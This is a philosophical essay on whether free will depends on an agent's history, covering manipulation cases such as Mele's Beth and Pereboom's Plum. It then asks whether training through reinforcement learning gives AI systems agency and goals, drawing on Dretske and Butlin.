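A boy as kind as Mickey might have become kind by copying his father, or because his parents gave him sweets for sharing. In principle, a hypnotist might have made him equally kind in an afternoon. Structuralism is the view that freedom depends only on how an agent's mind is organised when it acts, so once the boy is kind, it makes no difference how he became so. Historicism is the view that freedom also depends on how the agent came to have its values and capacities. Historicists claim only that some ways of getting values take away freedom that other ways leave intact. They need not accept the requirement in Strawson's Basic Argument that people create themselves.

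### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known structuralist account. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act the person's "will". A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

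A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug so that he understands them better. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to have the craving, but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want to act on it. Frankfurt thinks that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. He calls all other beings with desires "wantons", including very young children and non-human animals. A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

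Frankfurt compares three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it unsuccessfully. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring whether the craving moves him to act. The third, the willing addict, is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says that a person's will is free only if she is free to have the will she wants, and by this standard none of the three has a free will. But Frankfurt thinks the willing addict still takes the drug "of his own free will" and may be responsible for taking it, because he wants the craving to move him.

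If very young children are wantons, everyone starts out without free will. Frankfurt doesn't say how people come to have it, and on his account they could get it in many ways. Natural causes could determine that someone has it, she could have it by chance, or another person could give it to her. In a footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Both people may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people may each be fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment.

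In later work that Mele quotes, Frankfurt says that what causes a person to identify with her desires is "irrelevant" to whether she acts freely. He requires only that she be wholehearted about what she does and that her attitudes fit together reasonably well.

Gary Watson doubts that having the desires one wants to have is enough for free will. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from infancy to love the lives it has planned for them, and they might well have the desires they want to have. Watson also asks what gives second-order desires any special authority, since they are just further desires and a person could be as indifferent to them as a wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt replies that when someone commits herself decisively to a desire, no question remains about whether she wants to want it. That may stop the series of higher and higher desires,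 but it does little to answer the worry about Huxley's citizens, because thorough conditioning would leave them with no doubts.

### Beth wakes up with someone else's values

Mele has told several versions of a story meant to refute structuralism, one of which Cyr (2018) retells in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. At school, Beth was self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, but she worked on her character for several years and became exceptionally kind. As a boy, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but sometimes felt guilty about it, so he set out to become someone who could do it wholeheartedly, and succeeded.

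One night, while Beth is asleep, a team of psychologists erases her values and gives her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. She still remembers her old life, so the desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over, she finds that it fits her new values perfectly. She wants to act on it, so she kills him.

Beth meets Frankfurt's conditions as fully as Chuck would if he killed someone, yet many people who would blame Chuck think that Beth did not act freely. If they are right, structuralism is false. Mele also tells the story in reverse, with Chuck waking up as an admirable person for a day. Many people would hesitate to praise him for his good deeds, so sympathy for Beth may not fully explain their reaction to her case.

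Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing in 2002 that when a manipulator gives someone a new character, she is responsible for the actions that come from it, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Cyr defends him by pointing out that anyone's first free act must come from a character she had no control over. If that does not make a child unfree, he argues, it cannot make Beth unfree either. He grants that she is less free than most adults, much as a novice at tennis has less control over her serve than an expert, but he thinks she still counts as free.

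Cyr takes his title from a science fiction story by Greg Egan. In it, Mark, who can no longer feel pleasure, receives an artificial neural network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes everyone and everything. He then adjusts his tastes one by one, and eventually decides whom to fall in love with. Mark comes to think he is not very different from other people, who also have to make a life out of what their ancestors left them. One could object that Mark, unlike Beth, agreed to the operation and knows where his preferences came from. Cyr replies that ordinary people, like Beth, don't know exactly where theirs came from.

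His reply answers the point about knowledge but not the point about consent. The psychologists also did something to Beth that nobody does to a small child, which was to destroy a character that she had spent years making. Mele builds this into his own condition. He holds that a person is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
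- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, which she neither agreed to nor was responsible for, suddenly and radically changed them.
- As a result, she either cannot bring herself to act differently or could do so only by drawing on the new values.

This excuses Beth without excusing every child, since a child has no long-standing character to lose. But it applies to very few people, and it leaves open how a person's first values must arise for that person to be responsible.

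A less drastic view is that manipulation reduces blame. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* describes Billy, a good father of three young children, whom manipulators make selfish overnight. He wakes before the children and considers sneaking out to play golf. The paper suggests that we are right to blame someone like Billy less, but should explain away the feeling that he deserves no blame at all. This is easier to believe of Billy than of Beth, perhaps because most parents have felt a similar temptation.

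Some people may feel that the psychologists have replaced Beth with somebody else. If they are right, Beth did not kill George, and the woman who did had existed for only a few hours. Mele also mentions a real patient who became a paedophile because of a brain tumour and lost the desire when surgeons removed the tumour. Nobody planned that change, so if we would excuse him, our reason can't be that somebody did. But a tumour in that part of the brain can also weaken self-control, which a structuralist would count as an excuse.

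### Taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza are historicists who, unlike Mele, say what a responsible person's past must include. According to *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, a person makes the process behind her decisions her own by taking responsibility for it. She must see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also base these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way.

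A four-year-old girl knocks over her brother's tower of blocks. He cries, and her father is cross with her. When she helps rebuild the tower, her brother cheers up and thanks her. After a few hundred episodes like this, she has good evidence that what she does affects people and that they will be angry or grateful for it. She doesn't need to decide to be responsible, any more than she decides to believe that dropped cups break.

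Fischer and Ravizza's *Replies* (2000) applies this condition to two adults. Mary has always supported abortion rights, but a surgeon secretly gives her desires and values that make her oppose them. Judith has always been peaceful, but scientists give her a very strong urge to hit a friend. She could still resist it to prevent a nuclear war, for example, so she passes the test of reacting to at least one sufficient reason. Fischer and Ravizza think that neither woman is at first responsible for acting on her new values or urge, because she has not taken responsibility for the process that now produces her decisions.

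They add that Mary might take responsibility later, perhaps by learning about the surgery and accepting the result. But she would have to judge the result using the values the surgeon gave her. Beth approves of her new character within minutes of waking up, just as the psychologists designed her to. For Mary's acceptance to mean more than Beth's, she probably has to do more than approve. She might talk to old friends, reread what she once wrote about abortion, and find that she still disagrees with it for reasons she can defend.

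Fischer and Ravizza also supported historicism with cases like that of two people who are equally drunk and out of control, only one of whom is to blame for getting drunk. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this shows only that history matters when someone can't respond to reasons, and leaves open whether it matters when she can. Fischer and Ravizza agree that the example isn't decisive, but they think it would be odd for history to matter in one situation and not in the other.

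Their condition also makes responsibility depend on what people believe about themselves. Mele imagines Phil, a philosopher who has concluded that nobody can fairly be praised or blamed. Fischer and Ravizza accept that Phil is therefore not responsible for what he does, because he doesn't see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. This is hard to believe, since if Phil cheated a colleague, his philosophical conclusion would not seem to excuse him.

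Mele then supposes that surgeons secretly correct Phil's view of himself overnight. The next morning, Phil spends several hours helping to build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Fischer and Ravizza's condition implies that he doesn't, because he didn't base this belief on his evidence. But it seems mean to deny him credit for that reason. His generosity is his own and has lasted for years, and the surgeons changed only his opinion about whether he deserves credit for it. So the source of a person's values may matter more than the source of her belief that she is responsible.

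### Plum and the four ways of making a murderer

Historicism can explain why Beth differs from ordinary people, but the free-will sceptic Derk Pereboom argues that if determinism is true, no difference between them could make ordinary people morally responsible. He presents this four-case argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and revises it in *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014).

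In each case, a man called Plum kills someone called White for his own advantage. Plum often reasons selfishly, though not always, and moral reasons sometimes move him. He wants to act on his desire to kill White, and he would have held back if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He therefore meets Frankfurt's conditions for responsible action and responds to reasons about as well as many compatibilists require. What changes from case to case is how he came to reason this way:

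1. Direct control: just before Plum decides, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that this will lead him to kill White.
2. Programming at the start: neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life, so that he will reason selfishly as an adult and, in these circumstances, kill White.
3. Strict upbringing: Plum's family and community train him to reason selfishly, and finish before he is old enough to prevent or change what they are doing.
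4. Ordinary determinism: Plum grows up normally in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his selfish reasoning and the murder.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists control him directly. He then argues that nothing relevant to responsibility changes from one case to the next. It shouldn't matter, for example, whether the neuroscientists act a moment before the decision or decades before it. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible in every case is that factors beyond his control determine what he decides.

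The strict upbringing is the case that most clearly connects the science fiction with real life, because all children learn some values before they can question them. One might say that teaching differs from programming because it works through the child's understanding, which programming doesn't require. If Plum's aunt tells him that generous people always get cheated, he can compare this with what he sees, such as a neighbour who lends everyone her ladder and never lacks help when she needs it.

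But Pereboom stipulates that the training determines how Plum will reason. If that means it would have made him selfish whatever he noticed about the neighbour, his family were not really teaching him, and the case unsurprisingly feels like programming. Most upbringings are not like that. Even children of strict parents meet other people, argue and sometimes reject what they learned at home.

Pereboom could reply that in a deterministic world, the distant past also settled which neighbours Plum would meet and what he would make of them. A compatibilist then has to say that what matters is whether the outcome would have been different if Plum had met good reasons to be less selfish, not whether it was settled. This distinguishes a rigid upbringing from a responsive one. Pereboom could change the story so that Plum's upbringing is responsive too, but then it is much less clear that Plum is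 innocent. People regularly blame adults whose parents taught them to look after themselves first.

In *Free Will and Luck*, Mele argues against Pereboom's explanation of these judgements. He imagines that the neuroscientists' device has a very small chance of knocking Plum out instead of making him selfish. Nothing then determines that Plum will kill White, but if the device works and he kills him, people will be no readier to blame him. So they may be bothered by the manipulation and not by determinism.

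### The zygote argument

Mele offers an argument against compatibilism without committing himself to its conclusion. In it, the interference happens at conception rather than through devices or brainwashing. Schlosser quotes the story in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she works out which zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into someone who brings the event about, and she assembles that zygote atom by atom. Thirty years later a man called Ernie, who is sane, self-controlled and good at deliberating, thinks the matter over and does what Diana wanted. Mele adds that she planned everything else Ernie does.

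The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, the way Ernie's zygote came to exist does not differ significantly from the way any zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Historicists can't answer the story of Diana and Ernie the way they answer the story of Beth, because Diana doesn't destroy an earlier character. Ernie can grow up as other children do, learning from his parents' anger and thanks that his choices matter. He would then satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's condition, and Mele's condition wouldn't excuse him.

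### Two ways to answer

Compatibilists can deny that Plum and Ernie are unfree. In his "hard-line" reply to Pereboom, Michael McKenna (2008) goes through the four cases in reverse. He argues that someone undecided about compatibilism should start by treating it as an open question whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary case. If no difference between the cases affects Plum's responsibility, it is also an open question whether he is responsible when neuroscientists control him. Pereboom therefore cannot assume that Plum isn't responsible in that case.

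This shows that the argument can run in either direction. But many people are fairly sure that Plum is innocent when scientists are pressing buttons, and have no firm opinion about what determinism implies, so it seems reasonable for them to start from their judgement about Plum. Ernie is a better case for the hard line, because Diana does nothing to him after he is conceived. John Martin Fischer thinks it clear that how someone's zygote came to exist doesn't affect whether he becomes responsible. But in a passage that Schlosser quotes, he concedes that an opponent could take the comparison with Diana to show that ordinary determinism is just as worrying, and he calls the result a stalemate.

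Schlosser instead rejects the second premise of the zygote argument. A zygote carries very little of what will shape a person over thirty years, so Diana can't succeed merely by choosing its atoms. She also has to place it where everything that later happens to Ernie will affect him exactly as she intends, which nobody has done for an ordinary person.

Such arranging doesn't always matter. If Diana sets up a situation in which Eduard, an adult, will break a promise because of his character, he is as much to blame as if he had met the situation by chance. Schlosser says circumstances like these merely bring out the character a person already has. Other circumstances form a child in ways the child isn't responsible for, or change an older person in ways that person is partly responsible for. Schlosser thinks Eduard would not be free if Diana had arranged all the circumstances that formed and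 changed him.

Schlosser offers this last claim as an intuition, and an incompatibilist can ask why it should matter that Diana planned Ernie's life. Without her, chance and the laws of nature would have given him the same life, and he would have had no more say in it. Parents also arrange many of the circumstances that form their children, often with a particular kind of adult in mind. If planning removes freedom, then parents must leave their children free partly because their plans work so poorly.

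Stephen Kearns, with Schlosser's agreement, poses a dilemma for defenders of manipulation arguments. If Diana's planning helps to make Ernie unfree, then the story doesn't show that determinism alone would. If her planning doesn't, we need another reason to think that determinism makes him unfree, and stories without a manipulator only raise the original question. Patrick Todd replies that Diana can help us see that Ernie is unfree without making him so, just as a plumber's dye shows where a pipe is leaking without causing the leak. But plumbers trust dye because they can check the pipe in other ways, and nobody has an independent way to check whether determinism makes people unfree.

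### Education and indoctrination

If values that other people instil can be a person's own, we need a way to tell education from indoctrination. One suggestion is that educators appeal to a child's reason while indoctrinators bypass it, but this would make all parents indoctrinators, because nobody can reason a two-year-old into sharing. Judging by which values are taught works no better, because someone could terrorise a child into being kind.

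In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue that a child's first values are authentic or inauthentic only in relation to whether she can later be responsible for what she does because of them. On their view, parents must give a child some of the things that responsibility requires, such as moral concepts. They may also instil values without her agreement, as long as the way they do so doesn't undermine her responsibility as an adult.

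Suppose two girls grow up as vegetarians. Asha's parents explain why they don't eat meat and answer her questions. Clara's parents slap her if she asks and tell her that God hates people who eat meat. At eight, both girls refuse a ham sandwich without hesitation. At eighteen, Asha can listen to a farmer defend his work and judge whether he is right, while Clara panics and leaves the room. On Haji and Cuypers's account, Asha's parents educated her and Clara's indoctrinated her, although both taught the same value.

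A structuralist can accept this useful distinction. By the time Clara is eighteen, her upbringing has left her unable to consider certain reasons, and a structuralist who thinks freedom requires responding to reasons can say that she is less free because of how her mind works now. Historicism makes a difference only if two people have equally good minds and one is still less free because of her past. If Clara later recovers from her panic and considers the question as well as Asha does, it is hard to see why her childhood should still make her less free when she chooses what to eat.

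Haji and Cuypers's account also depends on a prior theory of what makes adults responsible. Pereboom's Plum can weigh moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. By compatibilist standards, his family may have given him a bad education without indoctrinating him. A sceptic would say that no education could make him responsible, so education and indoctrination would not differ in their effect on his responsibility.

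A child's history might begin to matter before the child is responsible for anything. McKenna thinks it doesn't matter how small children get their first values, as long as the values aren't so objectionable that they prevent moral agency. Mele disagrees, and imagines a nice child, Mickey, whose values are replaced overnight by manipulators with those of a little rascal. The next morning, Mickey gleefully does something nasty. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he was not yet responsible for having been nice. Mele suggests that this is partly because Mickey already had a little control over his old values.

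### Agents with no past

Beth and Mickey both lose something they had, so their cases don't show whether free will requires a history or only the absence of a bad one. To find that out, we need to consider someone with no history at all. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described such a being in a 1987 lecture, "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and appears to write articles on philosophy.

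Davidson thought that Swampman would have no thoughts. On his view, Swampman can't recognise a friend he has never met, and he can't mean "house" by the sound he makes, because he never learned the word by dealing with houses. If Davidson is right, Swampman lacks free choice only because he makes no choices at all. We would then learn from the story that a mind needs a past before it can think about anything, but we would learn very little about freedom. Many philosophers reject Davidson's view and would say that Swampman thinks as soon as he exists.

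David Zimmerman introduced the term "instant agents" for beings like this in "Born Yesterday: Personal Autonomy for Agents without a Past" (1999). They create a problem for any theory on which responsibility requires a history of action, because such a theory implies that no possible being could be responsible for its first action. Mele's condition doesn't imply this, because it requires only that a person lack a history like Beth's, and an instant agent has no history.

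Mele also describes an instant agent who may avoid Davidson's objection. Scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years and exercise its muscles. They then give it a complete copy of a normal adult's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting "minuteling" lives for no more than a minute. Mele says its thoughts can have content because its psychology was copied from someone who learned about the world in the usual way. If the minuteling and the original adult face the same moral decision and reason about it in the same way, a structuralist has to judge them alike. Mele takes no position on whether the minuteling is responsible. He believes it is a different person from the original. If it were the same person, its first action would have taken place long ago, and it would not really be an instant agent.

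Suppose Swampman can think and lives for longer than a minute. On his first morning he finds a wallet, considers handing it in and keeps it. He is not responsible under Fischer and Ravizza's condition, because his belief that people can fairly blame him rests on memories of things he never did. Over the next month he makes promises, breaks one and apologises, which gives him real evidence for the belief. Then he finds another wallet and keeps that too, for the same reasons and after the same amount of thought. Fischer and Ravizza would have to say that he may be to blame for keeping the second wallet but is not to blame for keeping the first, although he understood equally well both times that somebody would miss it.

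## What learning contributes to a machine's agency

Swampman has abilities he never learned. A new AI system can also do a great deal when it is first used, but it gained those abilities through a long period of training. The training might also have made it an agent, meaning something that acts rather than merely having effects the way a glacier does. Agency is necessary for free will, though far from sufficient.

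### How a current AI agent gets its abilities

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which produces text one word or part of a word at a time. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Other software uses the model's text to take actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and adds the results to the model's next input.

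Developers begin with pre-training. The model takes in part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that came next slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, but it will continue a rude letter as readily as a polite one.

In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. They may give it examples of good answers to imitate. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that bring reward. For InstructGPT, an early example from 2022, OpenAI based the reward on people's judgements of the model's answers. For programming tasks, the reward can come from automatic tests.

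Suppose a theatre uses the finished agent to repair its booking website, which sometimes sells the same seat twice. The agent reads the code, changes a line, runs the tests, finds that one still fails and tries something else. Its weights usually stay fixed throughout, but the failed test becomes part of its context, the text that the model takes in before producing each new word.

The context normally disappears when the job ends, so many agents have a memory, such as a file of notes that the software can put back into the context next time. A note that row J has odd seat numbers could help the agent a month later, even if its weights had not changed.

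### What a reward changes

The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates reinforcement learning with a method called Q-learning, which a well-known system used to learn Atari games. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it works out how wrong the estimate was:

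R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, and Q(s, a) is the old estimate for the action just taken. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

For example, a cleaning robot might start each run in a hallway. It can sweep the hallway for a reward of 1, which ends the run. Or it can enter the kitchen for no reward and then sweep up crumbs there for a reward of 10, which also ends the run. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and after each action the robot corrects its estimate by half the error.

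On its first run, the robot happens to enter the kitchen. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for entering stays at 0. The robot then sweeps the kitchen, and the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the estimate for sweeping there to 5. On the second run, entering the kitchen leads to a situation whose estimated value is now 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for entering rises to 2.25.

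| Runs through the kitchen | Estimate for entering the kitchen | Estimate for sweeping the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate for sweeping the hallway can never rise above 1. So from the third run on, the robot will head for the kitchen whenever it picks the action with the highest estimate, although entering the kitchen has never itself brought a reward.

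In slides for a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that a reward changes a simple network's weights only after the network has processed an input and produced an output. The reward therefore can't affect the choice it rewards, only how the network handles later inputs.

Developers of language models generally use methods other than Q-learning. In one common approach, the model makes several attempts at the same task. If three out of eight attempts to repair a website pass the tests, training makes the words and commands in those three more probable and those in the other five less probable, including any sensible steps the failed attempts contained. (Projective simulation, in which a system wanders at random through its stored experiences before acting, is another method that strengthens what led to reward.)

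### Dretske on the thermostat and the rat

The American philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know how the meaning of an inner state could explain what someone does. A vending machine reacts to a coin's size and weight, not its value. The meaning of a belief might likewise make no difference to behavior. If a man walks to the kitchen because electrical signals made his muscles contract, it is hard to see why it matters that he believed there was beer in the fridge.

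*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains Dretske's answer with a garage door that opens on a hot day. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. One could also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the doorbell. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. This is a structuring cause, which explains why the system has its connections.

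Dretske thought that meaning explains behaviour as a structuring cause. For example, a rat might be in a cage where pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs when the light is on, but at first it doesn't make the rat press the lever. After enough rewards, the state comes to cause pressing because it indicates the light. A brain state that indicated the hum of a fan would not have come to cause pressing. Dretske says that the state now represents the light, and he counts it as a simple belief.

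The metal strip in a thermostat also gained its control because it indicates the temperature, but an engineer who knew this wired it up accordingly. The engineer's beliefs and aims explain the connection, whereas nobody had to connect the light to the lever inside the rat's brain.

Dennett objected that evolution or design could also produce these connections, so it is unclear why they have to come from learning. One reply is that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, for example, change colour at the height of summer, but few people would say that thought governs the change. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying on its own and suggests that an agent may also need some independence from the information that went into making it.

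*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises another doubt by suggesting that a machine could leave the factory with inner states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to do so once it is in use. A designer could then install in advance much of what the rat had to learn, which would make the contrast between wiring and learning less sharp.

Like the rat, a trained network meets Dretske's conditions if they are read literally. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it guessed the category of each picture, and an algorithm adjusted its weights using the correct label. Some pattern of activity in the network came to indicate pandas, and training linked this pattern to the answer "panda" because it indicated pandas. Engineers chose the pictures and labels but not the pattern. AlexNet was both artificial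 and a product of learning, which counts against Dretske's 1993 claim that intelligence cannot be artificial because it has to come from learning.

Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, since AlexNet meets them but only labels pictures and doesn't pursue anything. Lockery and Stich think Dretske identified a kind of representation that is useful for studying animals but a poor model of human thought. So even if a network has simple beliefs in Dretske's sense, they may be nothing like a woman's belief that her daughter needs a lift home.

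### How reinforcement learning could give a system goals

Butlin's own account requires a kind of learning in which a system's choices affect what it faces next and the feedback doesn't specify the right action. The cleaning robot therefore has to learn which earlier choices led to reward, and it comes to enter the kitchen because of what it can do from there. By contrast, when AlexNet labels a panda, the label doesn't affect which picture comes next, and the feedback is the right answer for that picture.

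In Butlin's view, something is an agent if and only if it has come, at least partly through learning, to respond to different inputs in different ways, and the process that brought this about had what he calls sensitivity to instrumental value. He thinks that all agents in this sense have goals, and that nothing else does.

Butlin supports this with a comparison to biology. The heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that did so. Training can give parts of a network functions in much the same way, by keeping the weights that had good effects. But a heart has no goals, because Butlin thinks that goals belong to whole systems. He thinks a system gets them when learning favours actions for what they contribute over a whole series of interactions with its environment. We can then explain why the robot enters the kitchen by what doing so tends to lead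 to, and say that it has gone wrong if it ends up in a cupboard.

On this view, a robot that an engineer programmed to cross a maze is not an agent, however efficiently it crosses it, because it never learned. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't an agent either, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. But a robot whose developers stop its learning after training remains an agent, because what it learned still explains what it does. So fixed weights alone don't prevent a system from having goals.

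Butlin also considers copies of the cleaning robot. Engineers could record what the robot does in every situation and use these records as labelled examples to train a second robot to imitate it, much as AlexNet was trained. Butlin denies that the second robot is an agent, because nothing in its own learning was sensitive to instrumental value. He also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

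This is historicism about agency. Developers often train small language models to imitate larger ones, and Butlin's view has the awkward consequence that the larger model could be an agent and the smaller one not, even if both repaired the theatre's website in exactly the same way. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency by what a system can do, namely model what would happen if it acted in various ways. By this test, if two systems had the same workings, either both would be agents or neither would. But the cleaning robot would probably fail the test, since it stores how valuable its actions are but not what they lead to.

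Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) makes a stronger claim about systems that model their surroundings and search ahead, namely that they can act for reasons. A chess program that gives up a pawn because it calculates that this will win a rook might be an example. It would still fall far short of Fischer and Ravizza's standard, because it can't recognise reasons that have nothing to do with chess. List's conditions for free will also require more than goals.

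### Whether the goals are only the designer's

Someone might say that the cleaning robot has no goals of its own, because a person decided that crumbs were worth 10. Sripada raises a related worry in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. In his example, an agent's reward function, the rule that sets its rewards, favours cheese over grapes. The agent might choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese.

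The agent also cannot learn to prefer grapes for their own sake, because it learns by the standard its reward function sets. Sripada considers adding a higher reward function that selects the first one, but something outside the agent would then have to set the higher one. Making the agent sometimes choose at random would only make it less predictable.

Sripada says that either a designer or biology can set a reward function, and he thinks it plausible that humans also learn from one. Rats didn't decide that food would be rewarding. If rats still have goals, the fact that a designer chose a robot's reward can't by itself show that the robot has none.

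The reward also doesn't fully determine how a network behaves after training. If the crumbs in training were always under a table, the robot may keep searching under tables in a house where the crumbs are by the stove. Sripada could call this ignorance of where the reward is, but a robot that has stopped learning will never correct it. The designer wanted a robot that finds crumbs and got one that searches under tables, but it would be odd to say that this accident makes the goal more truly the robot's own. Whether trained values can be a system's own is a further question.

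Butlin doesn't claim that having a goal in his sense is the same as having one in mind. A woman saving for a house can think about the house and ask whether it is worth the trouble. The cleaning robot has only a history that explains its behaviour and provides a standard for judging it.

### Whether predicting text is acting for a goal

A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't seem to pursue anything, and Butlin agrees. In pre-training, the word the model predicts has no effect on the text that comes next. When people later use the model to write a story, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to use this. Even if it looked several words ahead to predict the next word better, Butlin would not call it an agent, because it would not be choosing words for their effect on what came later.

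Reinforcement learning may teach a language model to do things for their instrumental value. Butlin says that a language model can produce words for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. A model that learns to repair websites through reinforcement learning seems to meet both requirements, because the file it opens first determines what it reads next, and the tests score the whole attempt. If it learns to run the tests before changing anything because this leads to better repairs, it has learned to do something for its instrumental value.

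The case is weaker for a model whose reward comes only from ratings of single answers. If each answer counts as one action, the model resembles the system that learns which slot machine pays best, since one answer doesn't affect the next question. But if each word counts as an action, earlier words affect what the model can write later.

It's also unclear how much of a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. Butlin discusses inner states of language models that seem to represent things as good or bad and can influence which tasks a model chooses. He notes that these states appear to come more from modelling personas (the characters whose words a model learns to produce) than from reinforcement learning. A model might therefore choose an interesting task over a dull one because a character in a text would. On Butlin's account, a choice that came only from such imitation would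 not be an action, even if the same model acted for a goal when it repaired a website.

### How a child's learning differs

A child keeps learning while she uses what she has learned, but a language model mostly stops learning once it is in use, at least in its weights. One reason is that further training can destroy what a network has already learned. The system that learned Atari games lost its ability to play one game when its developers trained it on another. Researchers in continual learning try to build systems that can keep learning without such losses. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field's habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as continuing to adapt.

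A system with fixed weights can still learn from the consequences of its actions through its context. Butlin gives the example of algorithm distillation, in which researchers train a network on records of other systems improving by reinforcement learning. The network can then link rewards in its context to its own earlier actions and act differently as a result. The theatre's agent does something similar when it reads that a test has failed and tries another repair.

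Memory can carry such lessons from one job to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, consider this important because they think an agent's actions must depend on what it has individually learned and done. Following Steward, they describe agents as things whose behavior is at least partly up to them. For example, it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They judged that language models at the time were not yet agents.

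One proposal was to combine a language model with two existing additions, a design for simulated characters that record their experiences and consult them when making plans, and a set of tools for carrying out scientific experiments. Many agents now have some form of memory and tools. Copies of the same model start with the same weights, but each can build up different notes. However, reading such notes may not work as well as practice.

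Whether a deployed agent is still learning also depends on what counts as the agent. Abel (2025) argues in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that questions about a system's agency can be answered only relative to a frame of reference. The theatre's agent learned something about row J last month if its notes are part of it, but not if it is just the network, whose weights stopped changing before it started work. This question hardly arises for a child, because her memories and skills are all in one body.

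Children also choose some of what they practise. A toddler may drop a spoon twenty times to see what happens, and a girl who wants to join the football team may spend a month kicking with her weaker foot. Developers usually choose the tasks they train a model on, although a system that learns by acting influences which situations it meets. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes how AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without examples of human games. Its opponent improved whenever it did, but its developers had chosen which games it would learn.

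Chai and Railton also mention newer "Absolute Zero" systems, which may extend this approach to more subjects. In such a system, a language model learns by solving problems it sets itself, but the developers decide what makes a problem worth setting. The girl, by contrast, can give up football and take up the violin, or decide that she has practised enough. Her freedom is limited too, since her parents and teachers choose many of her lessons and much of her curiosity comes from biology.

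The difference is probably largest in revising one's own standards. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to choose sub-goals and plans. Humans and other animals also change their ultimate goals, and Chai and Railton see no reason in principle why an artificial agent couldn't. The theatre's agent might write itself a note to check refunds as well as seats, and so hold its later work to a higher standard. But the note doesn't change the weights that determine how the agent responds to such notes, and its developers decide whether to train it again.

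Sripada doubts that reasoning about morality would let a reinforcement learner escape the original standard set by its reward function. Suppose that function favours whatever serves the learner's selfish interests. The learner might conclude that it shouldn't deceive people even when doing so would benefit it. But this conclusion would not motivate the learner, and the learner could not knowingly and competently act on it.

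If humans are reinforcement learners too, the same would be true of them, though Sripada allows that people can come to care about new things. In his example, a boy who enjoys displays of athletic skill and his father's company grows up to be a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The team becomes a new source of reward for him, but it does so because of things he already found rewarding.

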